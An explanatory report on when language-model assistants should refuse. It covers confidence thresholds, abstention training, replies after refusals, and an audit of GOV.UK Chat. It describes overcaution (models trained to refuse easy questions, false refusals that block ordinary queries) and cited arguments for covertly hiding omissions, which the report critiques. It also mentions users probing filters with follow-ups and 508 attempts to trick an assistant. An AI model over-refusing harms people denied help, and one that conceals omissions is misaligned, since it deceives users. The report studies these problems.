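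To test whether confidence causes refusals, the researchers altered the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model refused 66.5% of these questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence.

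Models that use their confidence to decide when to abstain may not do it well. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, yet accuracy among its answers rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. It also followed instructions about confidence loosely. When the prompt told it to decline only below about 46% confidence, it still declined half the time at 80%. Gemma almost never declined under the same prompt until the researchers reworded it. The four newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested also missed the targets in their instructions.

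### "I don't know" labels and rewards

The simplest training method puts refusals into the training data. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests a form of this method called R-Tuning, in which the model answers each training question 256 times. If every attempt is wrong, the researchers replace the correct answer with "I don't know". They then train the model to imitate the revised answers. A question that the model gets right once in 256 attempts therefore counts as known. The labels also reflect what the model knew before training, and training may change what it knows. The method can also teach the model to refuse questions it could answer. On school mathematics problems, which were unlike the training questions, a model trained this way refused 91.3% and answered 2.4% correctly, compared with 83.0% correct before training.

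TruthRL uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. If abstentions also scored −1, the model would lose nothing by guessing. With three rewards, an abstention scores above the average for its question only when wrong replies outnumber right ones. An ideal learner would therefore refuse whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right. This is a confidence threshold of 0.50, well below the office's 0.80.

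The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model is given retrieved documents. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 40.6% |
| Rewards for accuracy only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 39.6% |
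| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 25.5% |

TruthRL has by far the lowest error rate. It also answers more questions correctly than the untrained model, even though it refuses three times as many. Part of its advantage must therefore come from better answers, and the table cannot show how much comes from better refusals.

### Comparing methods at the same coverage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that the usual scores mix the quality of refusals with their number, and they try to separate the two. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, compared with 8% for the second, but the second gives far more right answers. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what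 to refuse, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

The researchers therefore measured the coverage of each trained model, set an outside threshold to give the same coverage, and compared error rates among the answers. They split the error rate at coverage c as follows:

error rate = r/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of answers given. D is the share of refused questions that the starting model had got wrong. If two methods start with the same model and have the same coverage, they can differ only in A, which measures better answering, and D, which measures better abstaining.

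The figures below are the published results for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA at 72.7% coverage, scaled to 1,000 questions. The outside threshold uses semantic entropy, the score based on repeated answers.

| | Outside threshold | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the starting model | 398 | 398 |
| Removed by refusing | 237 | 235 |
| Removed by answering better | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong answers left | 161 | 118 |
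| Error rate among 727 answers | 22.1% | 16.2% |

Semantic entropy and TruthRL were almost equally good at choosing which questions to refuse, and TruthRL's advantage came entirely from better answers. The same was true on average across three models and three question sets. The starting model had wrongly answered 84.6% of the questions refused with semantic entropy and 84.3% of those refused with TruthRL.

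Abstention training would have seemed more effective at teaching the model to refuse if it had been compared with a weaker confidence score. The figure was only 59.5% with average token probability and 74.8% with the true-or-false check, but a better score can match the trained model's skill at refusing.

### Training for accuracy, then applying a threshold

If the advantage lies in better answers, a developer can train the model only for accuracy and use a separate threshold outside the model to decide when to refuse. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a model with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. They then trained a probe on the model's activations to score its answers. The table gives the average share of answers that were wrong, with coverage matched within each row. UCPO also trains with rewards, and the TruthRL row averages three versions with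 different rewards for abstaining.

| Abstention training method | Its own error rate | Threshold on the starting model | Accuracy training, then threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |
| TruthRL | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than applying a confidence threshold to a model with no extra training. TruthRL did better than that baseline, but training for accuracy and then applying a threshold beat TruthRL by 1.5 percentage points on average and won 17 of 27 comparisons. When the threshold used semantic entropy instead of the probe, the average lead was only 0.2 points.

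The two-step method's lead over TruthRL depends heavily on one model. The method won all nine comparisons on Qwen3 8B, which reasons at length before answering, by an average of 5 points. On Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it won eight of 18 and was 0.3 points worse on average. The 27 comparisons also overlap, since they use only nine combinations of model and question set. The results suggest that the two methods are about equal on ordinary models and that the two-step method may be better on reasoning models.

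All three models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they answered short factual questions from memory. The result may not hold for a much larger model, or for one that answers from a benefits manual.

As a side effect, accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially for Llama. The probe's performance fell less because the researchers retrained it on the updated model.

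### Why the refusal rate is hard to set by training

Changing the reward for abstaining does not always give a developer fine control over how often a model refuses. When Zhang and colleagues raised the reward from −1 to −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, and further increases had little consistent effect. Across rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. The same three rewards had a clearer effect in Wei and colleagues' tests on CRAG, where refusals rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7%. Their model was given retrieved documents and Zhang and colleagues' models were not, which may explain the difference. In both approaches, the developer has to train the model again for each new reward and learns the refusal rate only afterwards.

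Training can also teach a model to refuse questions it is able to answer. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points on average. They took 500 questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly at least 94% of the time when it had to answer. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of attempting them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. The probability stayed at 1.000 when the researchers removed the rewards for the hard questions, so the penalties on hard questions had taught the model to refuse easy ones.

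The model then has trouble recovering because the training signal becomes weak. If the model answers with probability p, the signal that changes this decision is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. Developers usually add a penalty that pulls the model back toward its starting point, but that pull shrinks by the same factor. A model with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

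Che and colleagues think TruthRL avoided this because of its mild penalty and probably because of its mix of training questions. Their remedy is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and to apply the threshold only afterward. The reward must depend on accuracy as well as on how well the stated confidence matches the outcome. Otherwise, a model with a 30% chance of being right could score better by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

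### Training a model to follow a target in the prompt

Abstention training would be more flexible if one model could follow a different confidence target for each question. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For each training question, the researchers stated a random target between 0 and 1 in the prompt and set the penalty for errors to match. The model failed to learn to follow the target. It refused at almost the same rate whatever the target was, and refused too often even when the target was 0. The researchers attributed this to noise from training on so many targets at once.

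In October 2026, He and colleagues found a more specific cause. The training method compares several replies to the same question, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that seven of eight replies are refusals and one is a wrong answer. The wrong answer's adjusted score is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the division cancels the larger penalty. This step preserves the target threshold only if the eight replies include a right answer, a wrong one and a refusal, which seldom happened. Che and colleagues independently derived a similar result, showing that when answers are rare, every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so the model learns a threshold of 0.50 whatever the developer intended.

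He and colleagues removed the division. High targets then produced penalties large enough to dominate training, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards and penalties for those targets. At a target of 0.90, a right answer scores +1 and an error −9 at the start of training, but +0.1 and −0.9 at the end. The ratio stays the same, so the best decision does too. When the researchers restored the division, the model again failed to adjust to the target. Doubling the number of replies per question did not make the older method work either.

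The revised method worked on models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Both refused more often as the target rose. On difficult mathematics problems, refusals increased fairly smoothly as the target rose in steps of 0.01, even up to 0.95, although the targets used in training went no higher than 0.90.

The model's accuracy tracked the target but sometimes fell short of it. The researchers averaged the shortfall over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. For the larger model, the average was zero on school mathematics, about 1 percentage point on questions with supporting documents, and 21 and 37 points on two tests of obscure facts. The result with supporting documents is the most relevant to a benefits assistant, which also reads documents. However, the large shortfalls occurred on the subjects the model knew least about, where it most needed to refuse.

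Putting a target in the prompt lets a trained model have more than one refusal rate, but this does not show that it works better than an outside threshold. He and colleagues also trained a model to state its confidence and applied a threshold to that confidence. The two systems had similar error rates at the same coverage, though the one with the target could refuse more questions. The other model stated its confidence only to one decimal place, so raising the threshold from 0.81 to 0.89 changed nothing. Neither of the October studies tested the other's method.

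### Training the model to report its doubts

Training a model to state its confidence falls between training it to abstain and checking its answers, because training improves the confidence score but the operator still sets the threshold. After their first method failed, Wu and colleagues rewarded correct answers and subtracted the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. On hard mathematics problems, this training raised the AUROC of the stated confidence from 0.715 to 0.902. Accuracy was 39.5%, slightly higher than the 36.1% from ordinary accuracy training.

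The model had trained only on mathematics, but some of the skill carried over to factual questions. AUROC on those questions rose from 0.561 to 0.704, although the model answered only about 6% of them correctly. Its confidence was still far too high, so an operator would have to use checked answers to set the confidence threshold.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a similar reward on factual questions. Expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. They also trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning when it reached a doubtful step, so that an outside program could decide whether to search for more documents. After this training, the program searched for 88.2% of the questions that the model would have got wrong, compared with 15.1% before. For the question about fruit-picking, the assistant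 could search the manual again before refusing.

### Changing the refusal rate after release

An operator often has to change the refusal rate of a live service. For example, refusals do more harm if the office's telephone line closes for a week, so the assistant should answer more questions during that time. If the government changes the housing benefit rules, the assistant should answer fewer until staff have checked it.

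| System | To refuse more | To refuse less |
|---|---|---|
| Outside threshold | Raise the threshold | Lower the threshold |
| Model trained with fixed rewards | Add an outside threshold | Retrain or replace the model |
| Model trained to follow a target | Raise the target | Lower the target |

In the second row, coverage can be lowered but not raised, because a model that says "I don't know" leaves no answer to release. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to a TruthRL model and could only reduce its coverage. At low coverage, the combination sometimes beat accuracy training with a threshold, so it may suit a service that will never need to answer more questions.

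Staff also need the missing drafts to count false refusals. With a model trained to abstain, they would first have to make it answer, perhaps with a different prompt, and that answer might differ from the one it would have given if it had not abstained.

A target in the prompt is almost as easy to change as a threshold, but the office has to rerun the model on its test questions for every target. With a threshold outside the model, it can score one set of drafts and calculate the result of every setting. A model trained for accuracy, with a threshold outside it, is therefore the sensible choice for most operators. It is usually the only choice for those who rent a commercial model, because they cannot train it to abstain. Abstention training makes more sense when a developer has to ship a model that runs on its own and the developer cannot control the software around it.

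### Sensitive questions need a separate lesson

None of these rewards teaches a model which questions the operator has forbidden. TruthRL scores only whether a reply is right, wrong or an abstention. Suppose the model replies eight times to the question about the fraud limit, giving the correct figure five times and declining three times. The average reward is 0.625 and each refusal earns 0, so training makes refusals less likely. "I don't know" labels don't teach this either, because the model can find the figure in the manual, so the question counts as known. A stricter target in the prompt fails for the same reason as a stricter threshold.

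The office could add sensitive questions to the training set and reward the model for refusing them. Someone would first have to label those questions, which is the same work as building a filter. The model would also need different wording for refusing a sensitive question and for refusing because of low confidence, so that claimants and staff could tell the two apart. When the head of the fraud team changed the policy, the office would have to retrain the model instead of just editing an entry in a filter's written instructions.

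## What to give the user in place of an answer

Of the 1,000 questions the benefits office received that month, the filter stopped 135 and the confidence threshold stopped 173. The people who asked them still need help. A second attempt may produce an acceptable answer after a low-confidence refusal, because the claimant can add a detail or a better model can read the manual, but if the filter refused the question as sensitive, answering it on a second attempt would leak information the office meant to withhold.

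| Destination | After a sensitivity refusal | After a low-confidence refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | The usual choice for confidential matters | A last resort |
| Link to an authoritative source | If the source is free to answer | If the source covers the question |
| Clarifying question | Only to check whether the filter misread the question | If a missing detail would settle the answer |
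| Partial answer | Facts without the opinion or the secret | The part the documents support |
| Second attempt or stronger model | No | Yes, with its own threshold |
| Person | If the person knows the policy | If an error would be costly |

Questions that are sensitive only because a wrong answer does grave harm, such as those about eviction deadlines, can follow the last column.

### After a sensitivity refusal

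In a good fixed reply to the fraud question, the assistant states what it will not discuss, offers help with a related subject, and tells the user how to reach a person. The reply might read: "I can't give details of how we check claims, but I can tell you which documents we may ask for. If you meant something else, call this number." The telephone number is for the 45 people whose ordinary questions the filter flagged by mistake.

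The system also has to keep refusing when the user tries again. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that NPR tested five chatbots before the November 2026 US midterm elections, and that four listed candidates to vote for when pushed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who received links to voter guides from Anthropic's Claude, but also advice to vote for Karen Bass as mayor.

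At the benefits office, someone who has just received the fixed reply might type "Just roughly?", which contains nothing sensitive by itself. The filter therefore needs to check the follow-up together with the refused question. Advisers also need to see the refused question, or people could get round the policy by phoning.

### After a low-confidence refusal

A clarifying question works when the documents give different answers for different cases. For the appeal deadline, the assistant can ask whether the claimant means an appeal or an informal review, and then draft again. If she has already said which she means, asking again wastes her time, and any disagreement among the sampled answers probably comes from a poor search or a gap in the manual.

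Partial answers are riskier than they look. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models on common voter questions from ten US states. Of the English responses, 16% were essentially correct but unclear or incomplete in a way that could cause a voter to miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. A partial answer should therefore state what is missing. For example, the assistant could give the seasonal worker the general rule on work abroad and add that it cannot tell whether his four months count.

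The same test suggests that narrowing a question can help. Utah asks voters for a four-digit identification number on mail ballots but accepts a matching signature instead. When the question was about that rule, 10 of 12 responses explained the signature option. Only 4 of 36 responses to broader questions about voting by mail did so, and most never mentioned the number.

A link is the best reply when only the source can look up the answer. Where to vote, for example, depends on the voter's address. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries, found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88.2% of its responses about where to vote and 33.6% of its other responses.

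One link, with a sentence on what the user will find there, is more useful than a long list of links. During the study, Google began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, while the share of responses that recommended the state's website fell from 55.6% to zero. The zero is partly a matter of definition, because a bare list has no text that could recommend a site, but a voter given ten links still has to work out which one is official.

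Operators should also check referrals in every language they serve. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about disputed election claims, the models pointed to official sources in 81% of English responses and 69% of Spanish ones.

Sending the question to a person is the most flexible option but often the slowest. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) reports that students at the University of South Carolina waited 24 to 48 hours for an email from an adviser and two to seven days for an appointment. The benefits assistant can save time by sending the adviser its draft and the passages it is based on. Of the 173 drafts below its threshold, 111 were right, so an adviser who checks a draft against the manual will often only have to confirm it.

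### Second attempts and their price

Varshney and Baral (2023), in *Post-Abstention*, studied what a system can do by itself after a low-confidence refusal. They tried three methods:

- **Rewording.** A separate model writes ten paraphrases of the question. The system answers each and averages the confidence it gives to every candidate answer.
- **Re-examination.** The system takes its ten most likely answers, and a second model, trained on the first model's right and wrong answers, scores each one. The new confidence score is a weighted average of the two models' scores.
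- **Offering a choice.** The system shows a person its two most likely answers.

With the first two methods, the system still refuses if the new score is below the threshold. The table shows re-examination on the SQuAD reading test at a threshold of 0.54. The counts are calculated from the published rates for 10,000 questions.

| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
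| First attempt only | 6,257 | 5,011 | 1,246 | 19.9% |
| With re-examination | 7,244 | 5,663 | 1,581 | 21.8% |
| Lower threshold, same coverage | 7,244 | 5,608 | 1,636 | 22.6% |

The overall error rate rises by only two points, but 335 of the 987 extra answers, or 34%, are wrong. The benefits office puts the cost of a refusal at £10 and an error at £50, so giving those answers would cost £16,750 and withholding them £9,870. The second attempt would be worthwhile only if an error did less than about three times as much harm as a refusal.

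The method also has to do better than lowering the confidence threshold, which takes no extra work. Here it made 55 fewer errors in 7,244 answers. Varshney and Baral report a total improvement of 21.81 on SQuAD, but this is the sum of the differences at about 50 thresholds, and the average is roughly 0.4 percentage points.

Most of the extra coverage came from greater confidence in the original answer. At a threshold of 0.5, the system had refused 3,411 questions, and it answered 1,110 of them after re-examination. It changed its answer in only 186 cases, which raised the number of right answers among those from 87 to 116.

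Rewording barely helped on SQuAD. It did better than re-examination on six of the ten other question sets and made results worse on two, so an operator has to test both methods on its own questions.

Offering two answers at a threshold of 0.6 lowered the error rate across all questions from 34.2% to 28.1%. The lower figure holds only if the person always picks the right answer when it is one of the two. An adviser with the manual open might do so, but a claimant offered "28 days" and "14 days" has no way to know which is right.

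The researchers chose a tiny answering model, with 11 million parameters, to leave room for improvement. The size of the gains is a poor guide to what current models would gain, but an office can make the same calculation for any second attempt by counting the right and wrong answers it gives to questions the system would otherwise have declined.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a wrong answer gets through. If each wrong draft has a 10% chance of scoring above the threshold, and the assistant gives the first draft that passes, the chance that one of three independent wrong drafts gets through is 27%. The office should limit the number of attempts and set the threshold using checked answers from the whole procedure, including retries. The same applies when the second attempt goes to a stronger model, as in Wang and colleagues' two-model system.

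### Reworded questions at a university

Torkian and Zhou's assistant answers students' questions about academic policy. When a student asks for course recommendations, personal data, or speculation about matters such as petitions, it refuses with a prepared reply before searching any documents. If it searches and finds nothing similar enough to the question, it refers the student to a human adviser.

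A strict filter of this kind leaves some students without an answer because their question about ordinary policy contained a forbidden term. When the assistant rejects a question as out of scope, it picks out the keywords and searches its documents for related material. If it finds any, it writes versions of the question that the rules allow, and the student can click on one to submit it. This step adds about 150 milliseconds.

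In a test of the filter, the assistant refused 12 of 14 questions that it should have refused and answered 14 of 15 harmless ones. With so few questions, the true share of forbidden questions it misses could be as high as 39% by the Clopper–Pearson bound. Torkian and Zhou did not test the suggestions. They left for later studies whether students click on them, whether students are more satisfied, and how often the suggestions are mistaken. The test used only single messages, so it could not show whether suggestions help a persistent user get closer to a forbidden answer.

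An office that copies the idea should send every suggested question through the filter again. For its most sensitive categories, it could also use the "just outside" examples from its own entries instead of generating suggestions. Someone who asks about the fraud limit would then see "What documents will you ask for if you check my claim?", which the head of the fraud team has already approved.

### Whether to give the reason

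When the assistant refuses because its confidence is low, it can nearly always explain why. For example, telling a claimant that the manual has different limits for appeals and reviews reveals nothing sensitive and shows her what she needs to find out.

A reason is useful after a sensitivity refusal too. It lets a claimant whose question was wrongly blocked know that there is a decision to appeal, and it stops others from rewording a question the system will never answer. But it can also confirm that a secret exists. For example, someone might ask whether a neighbour claims housing benefit. If the assistant replies "That is confidential" when the neighbour does and "I have no record of that person" when he doesn't, the first reply reveals that he claims it. The assistant has to give the same reply about every named person, and the safest way is to send it before looking anything up.

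A check on the drafted answer can create the same problem. A user might ask whether the fraud limit is £3,000, then £4,000, then £5,000. If the assistant says "No" to the wrong figures and refuses at the right one, the user learns the limit from the refusal. If a user can guess a secret this way, the question filter should block every question on the subject.

Rollings and colleagues, who compared ways of blocking answers in a secret-keeping experiment, argue that users should not notice the omission, because an obvious gap arouses suspicion and invites more questions. Users can check a lie against another source, but they can't check for information they don't know is missing. The researchers cite earlier research that found covert omission more effective than outright lying. They also suggest "glomarisation", a reply that neither confirms nor denies that the information exists.

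Rollings and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the benefits of requiring AI to be truthful may far outweigh the harms of honesty. They respond with the example of a company whose assistant could reveal how to build a bomb. The example shows that withholding information is sometimes right, but a plain refusal would withhold the instructions just as well. Their case for hiding the refusal depends on this leading users to ask fewer probing questions, which their experiment did not test.

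Whether the assistant should tell the user that it left something out depends largely on what she asked for. If a claimant asks how to report a change in income and the assistant removes the fraud limit from its draft, she still gets a full answer and needs no notice. If she asks for the limit and receives a paragraph about checks that omits the figure, she may conclude that no limit exists and act on that, so the assistant should tell her that it is withholding something. It should never say "I don't know" when the manual has the figure, because that is a lie and makes real low-confidence refusals harder to believe.

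OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) sets a related rule for political topics. The company designs ChatGPT not to conceal relevant facts to nudge users in a particular direction. Under that rule, a system could withhold a fraud limit, but it could not protect the office's reputation by quietly leaving out the number of decisions a tribunal overturned.

### How consumer assistants handle election questions

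In 2024, Google restricted its Gemini chatbot's answers about elections, explaining that the technology could make mistakes, and often linked users to Google Search instead. The fixed reply quoted in Fortune (2024) named the subject, gave the same warning and suggested the search engine. OpenAI had ChatGPT send people who asked certain questions about voting in the European Parliament election to the Parliament's official site.

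By 2026, the companies had largely moved to answering and linking at once:

- OpenAI puts registration deadlines, voting locations and other requirements directly into ChatGPT's responses, with links to official sources. The data come from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles them with state and local officials.
- Google likewise aims to give voting requirements and key dates within its responses, with direct links to official resources, according to Google's *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*. Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, lists Google's AI search features and the Gemini app among the products receiving official data.
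- Claude answers and also displays a banner that directs users to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service, as Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains. In Anthropic's tests, two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms.

In June, Bernard (2026) found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Gemini answered election questions while Google's ordinary search page still left out AI content. These policies cover only elections, so they do not show how the same assistants route health questions.

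Answering more questions also produces errors that refusing would have prevented. Bot Mutiny reports that in Dewey Square Group's study of seven chatbots, 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

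ChatGPT puts official data inside the answer, while Claude shows a banner beside it, but this difference may not explain ChatGPT's lead. De la Fuente and colleagues had already found a similar gap in June, before ChatGPT's integration went live: 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. They also reached both models through developer interfaces, which may lack the companies' election safeguards. The placement still matters to a voter who reads a wrong deadline and never clicks the banner. For renewal dates and appeal limits, the benefits office could have its assistant copy the figure from a table that staff keep up to date and link to the official leaflet.

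## Testing a system before and after release

Before release, the benefits office needs to measure how often its filter, its threshold and its replies for people who get no answer each fail. It needs to repeat these tests whenever the questions, the documents or the model change.

### Collecting and labelling the questions

The first step is to collect real questions from telephone notes, emails and the website's search box. Staff should remove names and case numbers but keep the misspellings and vague wording, because invented questions are usually too tidy. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 22,066 questions and answers based on GOV.UK, the British government's website. They modelled the wording on posts from forums such as Reddit, because questions that language models write unaided tend to be grammatically rigid and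 full of keywords.

Only a random sample shows how often the assistant will fail in use. Sensitive questions may be too rare in that sample to test the filter, so the office should add a second set of difficult questions and report its results separately. This set should include harmless questions that look sensitive, such as a report of identity fraud, and sensitive questions that are worded innocently. It should also include whole conversations, because earlier messages can affect the answers. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, interprets each question using earlier messages, and GDS's *About GOV.UK Chat* advises users that clearing old messages will make the answers more accurate.

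Staff then give each question two labels. The owner of the category decides from the question alone whether it is sensitive. Someone else checks the model's draft against the manual and marks it right or wrong, even if the filter would have stopped the question. If staff used a single label of "good" or "bad", they could not record that a draft was correct but gave the fraud limit to someone who should not have it.

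The office also needs a written rule for what counts as a refusal. Majithia and colleagues count an answer with a disclaimer as an answer. Under the labelling instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, a direct answer can count as a refusal, but only if it has sufficient caveats. "You have 28 days, but I'm not sure, so check your letter" is therefore an answer under the first rule and could be a refusal under the second.

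Software that detects refusals makes mistakes. The classifier that Majithia and colleagues used mislabelled about 1 valid answer in 150 (0.7%) as a refusal. Ten of their eleven models seemed to refuse fewer than 1% of questions when the prompt contained no examples, so many of those apparent refusals may have been valid answers.

### Running the filter and threshold alone and together

If the office records the draft answer, the filter's result and the confidence score for every question, it can calculate the effect of each mechanism from a single run. The table shows these effects for the earlier month of 1,000 questions, 100 of them sensitive. Its figures are based on the assumption that 27 questions, 18 sensitive and 9 ordinary, would fail both checks. The last column is the total of correct answers to ordinary questions, refusals of sensitive questions, and refusals of ordinary questions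 that the model would have answered incorrectly.

| Checks in use | Questions answered | Wrong answers | False refusals | Leaks | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 90 (9.0%) | 0 | 100 | 810 |
| Filter only | 865 | 85 (9.8%) | 40 | 10 | 865 |
| Threshold only | 800 | 26 (3.3%) | 116 | 80 | 778 |
| Both | 692 | 25 (3.6%) | 151 | 8 | 816 |

The percentages are error rates among answers. The filter prevents most of the leaks and the threshold most of the errors.

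The combined score in the last column is misleading because it counts a leaked fraud limit and an unnecessary telephone call as equally bad. The two checks together prevent 65 errors and 92 leaks and cause 151 false refusals, but they raise the score only from 81.0% to 81.6%. If the office chose by this score, it would use the filter alone, which gives more than three times as many wrong answers as the two checks together. Weighting each failure by the harm it does is better, but the office should still publish the separate figures, because other people may disagree with the weights. Majithia and colleagues likewise report refusals separately from accuracy.

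The office should then break down all four measures by category. Of the eight leaks, one might come from 60 questions about fraud checks and seven from 40 about party politics. The overall leak rate is 8%, but the rate for politics is 17.5%, so that category's entry needs rewriting. The office should also report the counts behind each rate, because a category with no leaks in 30 sensitive questions could still have a true leak rate of almost 10%, by the same bound the office uses for errors.

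### How GOV.UK Chat works

GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the guidance on GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built the first prototype in 2023 and opened the assistant to all users of the GOV.UK app in 2026. The assistant is a good subject for an audit because GDS has published much of the design and some of the results.

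The official transparency record from October 2025, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, and later technical documents describe these steps:

1. **Pattern check.** Software searches the question for telephone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user.
2. **Checks by a language model.** One check looks for attempts to trick the system. A router also sorts questions into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer, and chooses a way to respond.
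3. **Retrieval.** The system searches about 100,000 pages. GDS selects these from more than 700,000, mainly by removing types of document that are likely to contain personal data.
4. **Drafting.** Anthropic's Claude writes an answer from the retrieved passages, with links to the pages. According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the assistant gives a partial answer when the guidance does not support a complete one.
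5. **Answer check.** A second model call compares the draft with a set of rules, and the system withholds a draft that breaks any of them.

The first, second and fifth steps contain filters. The transparency record mentions an assessment of whether the system is likely to be able to answer, which is the closest thing to a confidence threshold. It gives no numerical score or cut-off, so nobody outside the project can draw a risk–coverage curve.

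The developers added the answer check in 2024, after testers who were trying to provoke failures found problems that the developers did not think they could fix by rewording the prompt. GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024) explains why they used one model call to check all the rules. Separate calls would have shown more clearly why a draft failed, but they would have been slower and more expensive. The developers noted that they would have to monitor the rate of false positives in live use, because blocking good answers would make the service worse. The current documentation, GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, shows that the check now returns the number of each rule that a draft broke, so staff can count refusals by rule.

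GDS tests each component separately, much as the plan above recommends. One test set pairs questions with their correct routes, and another pairs questions with ideal answers. A program described in GDS's *govuk-chat-evaluation* runs one component at a time and compares its output with the expected result. The team also tests the whole system, has experts read conversations, and monitors live use automatically.

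### What the pilots measured

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots:

| | Website | App |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Questions whose answers GDS reviewed | 1,084 | 1,338 |

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. Experts and automated tools judged the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. Many inaccurate answers dealt with only part of the question. In the website pilot, some people got no answer because of how they phrased their question, so GDS had the assistant ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. The assistant now answers 88% of the questions that government guidance should cover.

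If both rates held for the same 100 in-scope questions, about 79 would get an accurate answer, 9 a wrong or incomplete one, and 12 none. But GDS does not state that it measured the two rates on the same questions. If the 90% comes from a fixed test set and the 88% from live use, the test questions may be easier or harder than the ones people really ask. These figures also depend on how GDS counts clarifying questions and partial answers. Giving more partial answers could raise an assistant's answer rate and lower its accuracy without changing how useful it is.

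### What the figures leave open

Users made 508 attempts during the pilots to trick the assistant into an inappropriate or harmful response, and GDS reports that its safeguards stopped them all. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to Parliament, the minister Lloyd of Effra (2026) also reported that every attempt in the October 2025 pilot failed. Even with all 508 attempts stopped, the safeguards' true failure rate against similar attempts could be as high as 0.6%. A skilled attacker might do better than the people who joined a pilot. Several attempts by one person are also weaker evidence than the same number by different people.

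The more serious doubt is about how GDS found the 508 attempts. If it counted only those its own check detected, the total would leave out any successful trick that the check missed. The transparency record is more cautious than the headline figure and includes the caveat that nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

GDS did not give a false-refusal rate in its 2026 accounts of the pilots, launch or engineering. The transparency record lists precision and recall as measures for the router but gives no values. The 12% of in-scope questions that went unanswered are only a rough guide to the false-refusal rate. If the assistant would have answered nine in ten of them correctly, about 11 in every 100 in-scope questions were false refusals. If the guidance did not contain the answers, there were hardly any. The true figure could exceed 12% if GDS used the router's labels to decide what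 was in scope, because the calculation would then exclude ordinary questions that the router mistook for requests for advice. Measuring the rate would require experts to label a random sample of refused questions and grade the draft answers, including new drafts for questions the router had blocked before the model could answer.

Outside testers have found refusals that should be checked this way. A writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, and the assistant refused twice. On the third attempt, it said its response did not meet the content guidelines and told her to rephrase. She then asked how to reduce the value of her estate for inheritance tax purposes, and it refused again. The router seems to have caused the first two refusals and the answer check the third, so relaxing only one of these components might not have produced an answer.

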